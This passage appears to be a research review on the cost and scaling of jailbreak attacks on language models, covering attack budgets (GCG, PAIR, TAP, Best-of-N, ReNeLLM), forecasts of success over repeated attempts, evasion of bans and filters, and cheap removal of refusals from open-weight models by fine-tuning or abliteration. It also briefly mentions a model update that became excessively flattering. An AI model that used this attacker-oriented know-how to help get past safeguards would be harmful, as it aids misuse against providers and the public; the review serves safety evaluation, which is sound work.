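Suppose a fast attack has a ceiling of 60% and a C₀ of 50 TFLOPs, while a slow attack has a ceiling of 95% and a C₀ of 400 TFLOPs. With 50 TFLOPs, the fast attack succeeds 38% of the time and the slow one 11%. With 1,000 TFLOPs, the fast attack has leveled off at 60% and the slow one has reached 87%. Someone who tested both with a small budget would recommend the fast attack, but would switch to the slow one after running both to the end.

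Wang and colleagues found that attacks based on prompting tended to be the most compute-efficient, ahead of those based on optimisation. To find out why, they compared both kinds of update from the same starting point, and the prompt-based updates made more progress. This agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues' ordering of PAIR and GCG. The prompt-based attacks also had high success rates and produced text that was hard to tell from ordinary writing, so a perplexity filter would probably do little to stop them. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks typically succeeded more easily on requests for misinformation than on other requests.

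Repeated sampling can improve optimisation attacks. Beyer and colleagues shifted some of each attack's computation from searching for prompts to sampling replies from each prompt. Across the models they tested, this produced more harmful answers for fewer FLOPs. On every model, sampling was more efficient than continuing AutoDAN's search, although on two of them AutoDAN's starting prompts already worked so well that searching could improve them little.

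### Counting calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a different budget, giving each attack up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Every reply an attack asked for counted toward this limit, including refusals and blocked replies. The paper tested 11 attacks, all black-box, so it left out GCG, which needs the model's weights.

The size of the budget can change which attack succeeds more often. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model writes several versions of a request, drops the unpromising ones and develops the rest. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in the request and keeps trying. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate after 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 calls (96.0% against 91.5%).

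The final gap is small. With 200 requests, 4.5 percentage points is nine requests, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget. But the same reversal appears in the averages over five models on JailbreakBench:

| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
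| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The averages hide large differences between models. On HarmBench with 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-4o, and Best-of-N on 55%. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, TAP succeeded on 23% and Best-of-N on 71%. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' refusals are so uniform that AutoDAN-Turbo, another attack that learns from replies, has little to learn from. TAP may have the same problem, whereas Best-of-N makes random changes that don't depend on the content of the refusal.

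CodeAttack, a set of eight handwritten templates that disguise a request as a programming task, succeeded on an average of 91% of HarmBench requests across the five models. That was better than every automated attack except ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewrites the request and places it inside a ready-made scenario. ReNeLLM reached 99% and needed an average of fewer than four target calls.

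ReNeLLM uses few target calls partly because it first makes more calls to the attacking model. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed one target call and about 17 attacker calls, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7 attacker calls. He et al. treat this as a trade-off in which neither attack is better overall.

For someone attacking a hosted model, however, calls to the target matter far more than calls to the attacking model. The attacking model in these tests had 7 billion parameters, so ReNeLLM's ten extra calls to it, at about 700 tokens each, would take roughly 100 TFLOPs. An H100 running at 4×10¹⁴ FLOPs a second would finish them in a quarter of a second, or about eight seconds if inefficient code made it 30 times slower. The provider wouldn't see any of these calls. ReNeLLM also runs a filter on each rewrite, which He and colleagues didn't include in the count. PAIR's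 12 extra target calls would all go through the provider's systems, so ReNeLLM is the better choice for most attackers on a hosted service.

### FLOPs or target calls?

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the hardware and puts very different attacks on one scale, since computing a gradient, generating a rewrite and producing a judge's verdict all use arithmetic operations.

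He and colleagues object that these operations aren't interchangeable for an attacker. Two attacks may use the same number of FLOPs while one sends the provider a single request and the other risks a ban by sending hundreds. Outsiders can also count calls to a closed model, but they generally can't calculate the FLOPs because they don't know how many parameters it uses.

An attack's calls can be conspicuous to the service it targets. The ReCode attack combines a single rewrite with ready-made framing and random changes that take little compute. When its developers used it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they made 1,580 calls to cover 100 requests, and the service marked 40% of the replies as filtered. An ordinary customer with more than 600 filtered replies would run a considerable risk of losing the account.

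But counting calls has limits too. He et al. acknowledge that it leaves out the number of tokens, the price and the work of writing templates, and their tests don't cover attacks that unfold over a conversation. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) considers an attack that surrounds a harmful request with long, harmless text, and sets a budget for the tokens the target processes. Longer text makes each attempt more likely to succeed but allows fewer attempts, a tradeoff that disappears if the budget counts only calls. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best length was about 1,000, which allows nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000, which allows only five.

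The choice of measure can even change the best way to run a single attack. In Best-of-N, the attacker can ask for one reply to each random variation of a request, or for several replies to the same variation. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that one reply per variation is best if every reply uses the same amount of the budget. But if the budget is measured in computation, further replies to the same variation use less of it, because the model can reuse its work on reading the prompt. The paper's fitted model puts the optimum at about four replies per variation when reading a prompt takes as much computation as writing a reply, and at about nine when reading takes four times as much.

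Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting several measures of the resources an attack uses. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) studies an attack that interferes with a model's internal calculations, so it needs few finished replies but runs the model many times to prepare them. The paper therefore reports replies, FLOPs and seconds per successful attack separately. A study that has to choose one measure should use the resource that is scarcest for the attacker in its threat model. This is usually computation for someone with downloaded weights and calls to the target model for someone using a hosted one.

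### Which results hold up

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Boreiko and colleagues let each attack run to its own stopping point and compared how often it succeeded. Ehghaghi and colleagues mainly compared how little compute each attack needed for its early successes. As the two curves above illustrate, an attack can come first in one comparison and last in the other.

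Attacks with the same name can also involve different amounts of work. Ehghaghi and colleagues use "GCG" for a search from scratch that runs for up to ten steps. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* uses it for trying five finished strings, two of which came from the original researchers' published code.

Defences can change the results as much as budgets do. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two ways of spending 100 queries per request on Llama 3.1 8B protected by the SAGE defence. Random character changes raised the success rate by 3 percentage points, while variations that disguised the request as code raised it by 62 points, from 4.7% to 67%. Best-of-N's 96% success rate on the same model without SAGE is weak evidence of how well the attack would do with SAGE in place.

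GCG's heavy use of computation is one of the better-supported findings. Ehghaghi and colleagues found it less efficient than prompting, and Wang and colleagues found the same of optimisation attacks in general. But prompting may not be more efficient when the budget counts calls to the target model, since an attacker can compute GCG's attack string on a stand-in model.

ReNeLLM needs far fewer target calls than PAIR, and *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that it also uses far fewer tokens per query. Each attack kept the settings from its original paper, so this isn't a test under equal budgets. PAIR does better only on the number of calls to the attacking model, which usually take the least compute.

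Templates do well under every measure in these studies. They used the least compute in Ehghaghi and colleagues' FLOP counts, CodeAttack needed at most eight target calls, and the best-performing attack in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison starts from a template. None of these budgets includes the work of inventing the templates.

That advantage is much weaker against newer closed models. He and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with up to 20 calls per request and a stricter judge. CodeAttack succeeded on 33%, 11% and 11% of requests respectively, and TAP on 50%, 12% and 43%. TAP could use all 20 calls while CodeAttack ran out of templates after eight, but real attackers who rely on templates would face the same limit. ReCode, which uses templates as only one part of its attack, succeeded on 85%, 80% and 46%, and needed an average of only about seven calls against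 GPT-5.

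## How success grows with repeated attempts

A language model's replies are partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated, and an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, someone who tries 500 times has about a 99% chance of getting an answer. Testing thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so developers would like to predict the result from a much smaller test.

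### Ten thousand attempts

Most work on this question builds on the Best-of-N method. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests, with scrambled letters, odd capitals and changed characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered, with 41% within 100 altered versions, and with 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%.

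These successes depended heavily on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text prompts again, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. The altered prompts that worked also shared no obvious pattern. A Best-of-N success is therefore less useful to other people than a universal jailbreak, but it still gives the attacker the answer they wanted.

The success rates followed a fairly regular curve, which Hughes and colleagues described with a power law:

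−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives a = 3.436 and b = 0.312. With these values, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). The formula gives success rates of 44% after 100 attempts and 82% after 10,000, slightly above the measured 41% and 78%.

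Hughes and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law.

### Why the curve flattens

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average success rate on one attempt, overestimates success after N attempts because some requests are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so later attempts go to requests with a far lower chance of success than the average. Hughes and colleagues found that the order of difficulty was similar on most pairs of models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so the differences aren't just noise.

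*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences with a Beta distribution over θ, the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. A Beta distribution covers quantities between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes, depending on its two parameters, α and β. The average of θ is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have a θ close to zero.

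A request survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. The share of requests still unbroken is the average of this over the whole distribution:

1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^N · θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β) dθ

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The two powers of (1 − θ) combine, so the integral has the same form as the one that defines B, with β + N in place of β:

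1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation is good once N is well above β.

Intuitively, the requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with a θ below about 1/N. The share of a Beta distribution that lies below a small value x is proportional to x^α. Setting x = 1/N shows why the unbroken share falls as N^(−α).

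Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 5. The average chance of success on one attempt is 0.5/5.5, or about 9%, and the unbroken share is about 2.18/√N. The table compares this with the unbroken share if every request had the same 9% chance.

| Attempts | Requests differ (α = 0.5, β = 5) | Every request has the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 43% | 61% |
| 100 | 79% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 100% |
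| 10,000 | 98% | 100% |

After 100 attempts, the wrong method leaves about one request in 14,000 unbroken, while the Beta model leaves one in five.

The simple method gives the right answer when an attacker will accept any harmful reply and picks a new request at random each time. Every attempt then has the same 9% chance of success, so 100 attempts almost certainly produce at least one. The chance of success grows more slowly with repeated attempts for an attacker who wants instructions for one particular weapon.

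The Beta model also explains the earlier power law. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share, so b corresponds to α.

### Forecasting from a small test

Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER. They make n attempts at each request and find the α and β that best explain the number of successes. They then start from the success rate measured at n attempts and extrapolate:

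ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

With α = 0.5, for example, making ten times as many attempts divides the unbroken share by √10, or about 3.2.

The tests of SABER covered all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Each combination included 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, so predictions could be compared with measured success rates. Using only 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

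A comparison method that took each request's measured success rate at face value had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats any request that failed 100 times as one that will never succeed. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted a success rate of 77%, while SABER predicted 89% and the true rate was 93%.

Most of this test extends the number of attempts only tenfold, yet SABER's largest error was still 6 points. When SABER was wrong, it usually underestimated success. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations.

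Fitting the power law as a straight line on logarithmic axes is simpler but less reliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the success rates for 10, 20 and 50 attempts all come from the same set of replies, so they aren't independent measurements, and some are much noisier than others. The law may also hold only for large N, which a small test doesn't reach. In their tests, the straight line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Their own method fits a Beta distribution to the counts, much as SABER does.

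The accuracy of the estimated curve also depends on how a tester spreads attempts across requests. Kazdan and colleagues send the next attempt to whichever request has succeeded least so far, because the hard requests determine the curve at high attempt counts. This helped a lot in simulations with a few very hard requests, but they couldn't isolate the benefit on real data. Feng and colleagues simulated a fixed total of 10,000 attempts and estimated α most accurately with about 1,000 requests and ten attempts each. HarmBench is too small for that design, because only 159 of its requests suited their test.

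### Budget@τ

A developer may prefer to ask how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate τ. Feng and colleagues call this Budget@τ. Solving the formula above for N gives

Budget@τ ≈ [Γ(α + β) / (Γ(β)(1 − τ))]^(1/α)

Two models with the same score on one attempt can have very different budgets. Suppose one model has α = 1 and β = 10, and another has α = 0.2 and β = 2. Both give in to 9% of requests on the first attempt. The first reaches a 90% success rate after 90 attempts, and the second after about 160,000. On the second model, many more requests have almost no chance of succeeding, balanced by a few that succeed easily. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means a modest budget, but their formula implies the opposite.)

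Of two real models, the one that is harder to break in a single attempt can be easier to break over many. With random text changes and one of the two judges, Feng and colleagues' fitted values imply a first-attempt success rate of about 15% on GPT-4.1-mini and 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 93% on GPT-4.1-mini and 98% on Llama.

Llama reached 95% after 484 attempts, and SABER predicted 466 from a test with 200 attempts. In two other cases, it predicted 382 and 197 attempts, when the actual numbers were 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and over longer ones the exponent 1/α magnifies small errors. If the second model above had α = 0.22 and β = 2.2, its first-attempt score would be the same, but its budget for 90% would fall from 160,000 attempts to about 64,000. A large Budget@τ is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

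### Searching less and sampling more

Attacks that search for a good prompt also succeed more often with repeated attempts. GCG samples only one reply at the end of its search, and that reply takes less than 0.01% of the attack's computation. When Beyer and colleagues shifted computation from searching to sampling in GCG and four other attacks, success rates on four small open models rose by up to 37 percentage points for the same number of FLOPs. In the best cases, the attacks matched their original results with about a hundredth of the computation. Sampling 100 to 200 replies usually matched those results with the least computation.

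With GCG, sampling 50 replies instead of one raised the attack success rate from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 73% on the smaller Gemma 3 1B. Which model looks safer therefore depends on how many replies the test samples.

This seems to be because the search achieves less than the compute it uses would suggest. GCG made the models refuse less often, but on most models the replies that weren't refusals became no more harmful as the search went on. Harmful replies already appeared occasionally in the early steps, so someone who sampled enough could find them without finishing the search. For three of the five attacks, later prompts were mostly no better than the first.

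Searching for a better prompt still matters against a model that almost never complies. One version of Llama 2 7B had extra training to recover after starting a harmful answer. Sampling 1,000 replies to the plain request broke it on only 9% of requests, while searching with GCG and then sampling 50 replies broke it on 37%. The comparison isn't equal, because GCG used roughly 20 times as much computation.

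Best-of-N benefits from a better starting prompt in the same way. Hughes and colleagues began each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of examples of a model complying. This prefix alone worked on only 6% of requests, but adding it to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### Judge errors add up

An automatic judge's mistakes accumulate over many attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, then after 100 attempts per request it will have counted about 10% of the requests the model never complied with as successful attacks. That figure rises to 63% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000.

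Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by reading every flagged reply themselves. But their attack had often stopped at the false alarm, so they counted the request as unbroken even though more attempts might have succeeded. They think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off.

Other results depend more heavily on the judge. In *Escaping Alignment*, which studied Best-of-N on small open models, the Granite judge flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful and the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers of a sample agreed with only 14% of Granite's flags, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. They also found harm in about 3% of the replies that neither judge had flagged. Since the vast majority of replies went unflagged, the judges may well have missed more harmful replies than they caught.

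Beyer and colleagues used their human ratings of 400 replies to correct for false alarms by the judge. The correction lowered GCG's success rate with 50 replies on Llama 3.1 8B only from 65% to 62%, because most requests counted as successes had several flagged replies, at least one of which was probably harmful. The correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will probably misclassify similar replies to it, so the true rate could be considerably lower.

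### The hardest requests

Forecasts for very large numbers of attempts depend on the requests that a small test measures least accurately. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. If the model or a filter reliably blocks a share π of requests, the rate instead levels off at 1 − π. With π = 10% and the other requests following the earlier example, the success rate would be 71% after 100 attempts and 88% after 10,000, and it would not reach 95% at any budget.

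A small test can't distinguish a request that rarely succeeds from one that never does. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row 99% of the time, and an impossible request will always fail. Feng and colleagues give a formula that accounts for impossible requests, but using it requires an estimate of π.

*Escaping Alignment* challenges the Beta curve from the other direction, finding that the exponent isn't constant and that the unbroken share falls faster and faster as attempts increase. Its model replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests. Using small tests to predict the result of 10,000 attempts on two Qwen models, the Beta model typically misestimated the unbroken share by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and the new model by about 1.2. Most of these experiments added noise inside the language model, which requires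 access to its weights, so they are weaker evidence about attacks on hosted models. But the result fits the tendency of SABER and the original power law to underestimate success.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report an even faster change. When they added strings from attacks such as GCG to the requests and sampled repeatedly, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell exponentially on weaker models. They argue that this happens because a strong enough attack gives even the safest request a minimum chance of success. If that minimum is 1%, each further attempt breaks at least 1% of the remaining requests on average. A stronger GPT model still followed the slower power law under attack.

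*Escaping Alignment* offers a more mundane explanation, that the list of requests is too short. Once only the hardest request on a list remains, the curve shows only that request's chance of surviving, which falls exponentially with more attempts. In the paper's data, the change came later when the list was longer, as this explanation predicts. However, those experiments didn't use GCG strings, so they don't rule out Halder and colleagues' account of stronger attacks. Under either explanation, a list of 159 requests can't confirm a forecast of 99.9% success, because a single unbroken request is 0.6% of the list.

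### Bans, filters and patches

All these formulas assume that the attacker can keep trying and that each attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attacks such as PAIR, which use earlier replies to adjust later attempts. It also excludes cases where the provider reacts to the attempts.

Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance that the provider closes the account, so an account lasts about 100 attempts on average. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 5, an attacker with one account would break about 70% of requests, compared with 79% for someone guaranteed 100 attempts. Reaching 98% would take 10,000 attempts and therefore about 100 accounts. Bans make repeated attempts more troublesome, but they don't stop an attacker who can easily open new accounts.

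A filter can make bans much more effective. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) tested a second model that reads each prompt before the target model does, and it blocked about 99.7% of altered prompts. If the filter is equally likely to miss any altered prompt, about one in 330 gets through, so the attacker needs about 330 times as many attempts (the paper estimates 500), but the exponent stays the same. In the example, the budget for 90% success would rise from about 470 attempts to nearly 160,000, and the provider would have almost all of them in its logs as blocked prompts. The alterations probably helped the filter because they look suspicious, and it missed two of the harmful requests when they were worded plainly.

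Patches are less likely to interrupt a single search. At one attempt per second, 10,000 attempts take under three hours, and an attacker can run many at once because no attempt depends on the reply to another. A patch does more to protect against later attackers, who will face new values of α and β. The developer will have to measure these values again because forecasts made before the patch no longer apply.

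## Open weights and cheaper stand-in models

Bans, filters and patches all depend on the provider running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately and change it. An attacker can remove its refusals and ask it for help directly. An attacker who wants help from a closed model can use the open model as a stand-in, developing an attack there before trying it on the closed one.

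### What a download leaves behind

A hosted model usually has refusal training, input and output filters, and some monitoring for misuse. Only the refusal training is in the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer can publish filters along with the model, but the user can disable them. Rate limits and bans don't apply to users who run the model themselves, because no provider is counting their requests or managing their accounts.

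Developers also can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them publicly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, argues that an open model without refusals would suit terrorists very well, because it leaves no logs and no provider can withdraw it. This is fully true only for people who own their hardware. Someone who rents processors, or pays another company to run the model, still has a supplier. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, wants these suppliers to check on customers who run such models at scale.

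### The price of removing refusals

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, using what was then the most capable open-weight model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones. This took one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, went from 62% to 63%.

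A year later, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) did the same to Llama 3 for much less. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes on one data-centre processor and cost under $0.50, and the 70-billion version took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

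The fall from $200 to $2.50 exaggerates the progress. Volkov's figures cover only processor time, and one of the two datasets was the roughly 5,000 questions and answers that Lermen and colleagues had already paid to produce. Someone without a dataset would have to write, generate or find one, though a much smaller one may be enough. *TamperBench* (2026) cites several studies in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals, and Hadley describes a case where someone removed a commercial model's safety behaviour with ten examples and a few dollars.

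Anyone who reuses the attack pays even less. Volkov points out that the added weights fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama. In the smartcard evaluators' terms, identification costs a few dollars and exploitation costs nothing. Someone published a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals 20 days after Meta released the model.

*Token Buncher* (2025) later estimated that harmful fine-tuning takes 1.00 to 1.83 processor-hours. An attacker could also avoid refusal training by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and teaching it to follow instructions, which the paper puts at 500 to 2,560 processor-hours. If the processors were H100s at $2.95 an hour, fine-tuning would cost $3 to $5.40 and starting from the base model $1,500 to $7,600. If the developer also publishes the base model, the cost of starting there limits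 how much the developer can gain by making refusals harder to remove, since a skilled individual with $10,000 can afford it.

### Editing the weights without training

Since 2024, attackers have also been able to use abliteration, which requires no training. A model's internal activity differs in a fairly consistent way between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Abliteration estimates this difference from examples and edits the weights to suppress it. It takes a few hundred prompts and a single processor, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026).

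Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, editing 24 open models that ranged from 0.6 billion parameters to 1 trillion (Kimi K2). They work for a security company and wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on their own test questions, but only from 88% to 51% on questions from public benchmarks.

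The study used about 600 processor-hours, or 25 per model, including the tests. At the H100's market price, 25 hours would cost about $74, though the study used newer H200s, which probably cost more. Larger models also need more memory. Hadetskyi and colleagues' eight H200s had 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, too little for Kimi K3, which needs 1.56 terabytes. Ten hours on eight chips with enough memory for K3 would cost up to $870, which is nearly all of a novice's $1,000 budget but trivial for an organised group. Hadley wrote in July 2026 that nobody outside Moonshot could say how well K3's safeguards would survive an attempt to remove them.

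Hadetskyi and colleagues found that larger models were not more resistant to edits meant to remove refusals. The type of safety training and the model's architecture predicted the outcome better than size did. Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 kept their refusals at every edit strength tested, while Phi-4-mini and Llama Maverick lost theirs in every category of harm. However, every model got the same standard edit, so an attacker who adapted the method to Mistral-Large, or trained the model further, might still succeed.

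Young tested whether newer models resist better by comparing an older and a newer release in five pairs of models. Each method had 100 tries at finding a good edit, and an automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After the standard kind of edit, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older one's to 37 points higher. After a newer kind, which adjusts the weights by optimisation, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one increase, for the standard edits on the OLMo models, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Some newer models are harder to strip of refusals, but there is no general trend. Young measured only what a fixed search could achieve, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more refusals.

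### Making tampering more expensive

Casper and colleagues accept that enough training will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it burdensome. Researchers usually measure this burden in training steps, each of which adjusts the model using a small batch of examples. Ordinary safety training and methods meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge both fail within dozens of steps. Designers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps.

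Even the step counts that defence designers report translate into little money. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that multiplies the necessary steps by ten might therefore raise the price from $3 to $30, which would deter almost nobody. Obtaining the training data could be a bigger obstacle than the computation, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how big.

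Attackers can also avoid the kind of tampering that a defence was built for. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defences against harmful fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues instead used abliteration, which doesn't involve fine-tuning, on Llama 3.1 8B with each defence. The table shows the attack success rate before and after abliteration.

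| Added defence | BeaverTails requests | AdvBench requests | HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR did much better, but elsewhere the paper reports that what seems to be the same attack succeeded against TAR 68% of the time on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, so it is uncertain how much protection TAR gives.

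These rates also tend to overstate the attacker's success. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version complied. As with repeated sampling, this gives the judge 96 chances to wrongly mark a response as compliant. But a real attacker could use far fewer versions. Ten versions, chosen for their success on separate requests, achieved an average of 85% of the success rate of all 96.

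Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist abliteration, which lowered its success rates by 10% to 20%. Other defences have done better in their designers' tests. Young describes one that plants false signals to misdirect the edit, and it cut abliteration's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Each of these results covers only one kind of tampering, and an attacker can choose another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists eight kinds, including further training, merging models and compressing them, and concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across all of them.

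### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training and its hardened versions leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep users from reaching it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes removing dangerous text from the data before training open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, well above the several hundred that other methods withstood in outside tests. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

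Abliteration removes a model's refusals but doesn't add knowledge, so it shouldn't help much against a model trained on filtered data. The attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which requires accurate texts on the subject as well as examples of compliance. Someone who can find those texts and tell which are accurate probably needs less help from the model.

An attacker may not need to train the model at all. Casper and colleagues describe a test in which a model with little knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker running their own copy can connect it to a search engine, and no provider will see the searches. It is still unclear how much worse a model that lacks this knowledge but has a search engine would do on a complex real task than a model that has the knowledge.

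Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than others. It has worked best when developers removed a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity. One version had little effect on gpt-oss. Hacking is a particularly hard case, because a model that knows nothing about breaking into computers will be of little use to the people defending them.

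### Open and closed models compared

In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three jailbreaks had success rates between 98% and 100% in every area. The quickest took about 15 minutes of effort and worked every time. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it needed no changes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop.

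Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's official service, without using the model's weights, so a closed model with equally weak safeguards would have failed too. Publishing the weights matters more after the attacks are found, because DeepSeek can fix its own service but not the copies others have downloaded.

Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, compared six open and closed models on the same 1,849 human-written prompts (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). A response counted as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

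On these figures, an attacker would get at least 44 times as many useful answers from the worst open model as from the best closed ones. This ratio compares the extremes, so it doesn't describe a typical open model. It also covers only single prompts to unaltered models. An attacker who first removed the open model's refusals would presumably get well over 44%, and one who kept rewording requests to the closed models might get more than 1%.

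Hadley's test of terrorism requests shows that some open models are good at refusing as released. It covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and nearly 2,500 responses. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest alongside the closed model Claude, and China's MiniMax came close behind. The test also included two models whose refusals other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A buyer comparing models as released may therefore find little difference between a good open model and a good closed one, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to expect that someone will remove the refusals.

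The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its staff take to break them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) says that one model took them about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew, and another released six months later took over seven hours. According to FAR.AI's written summary of the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies does not give this ratio in the talk, saying only that there has been "much, much less progress" when attackers can alter the weights.

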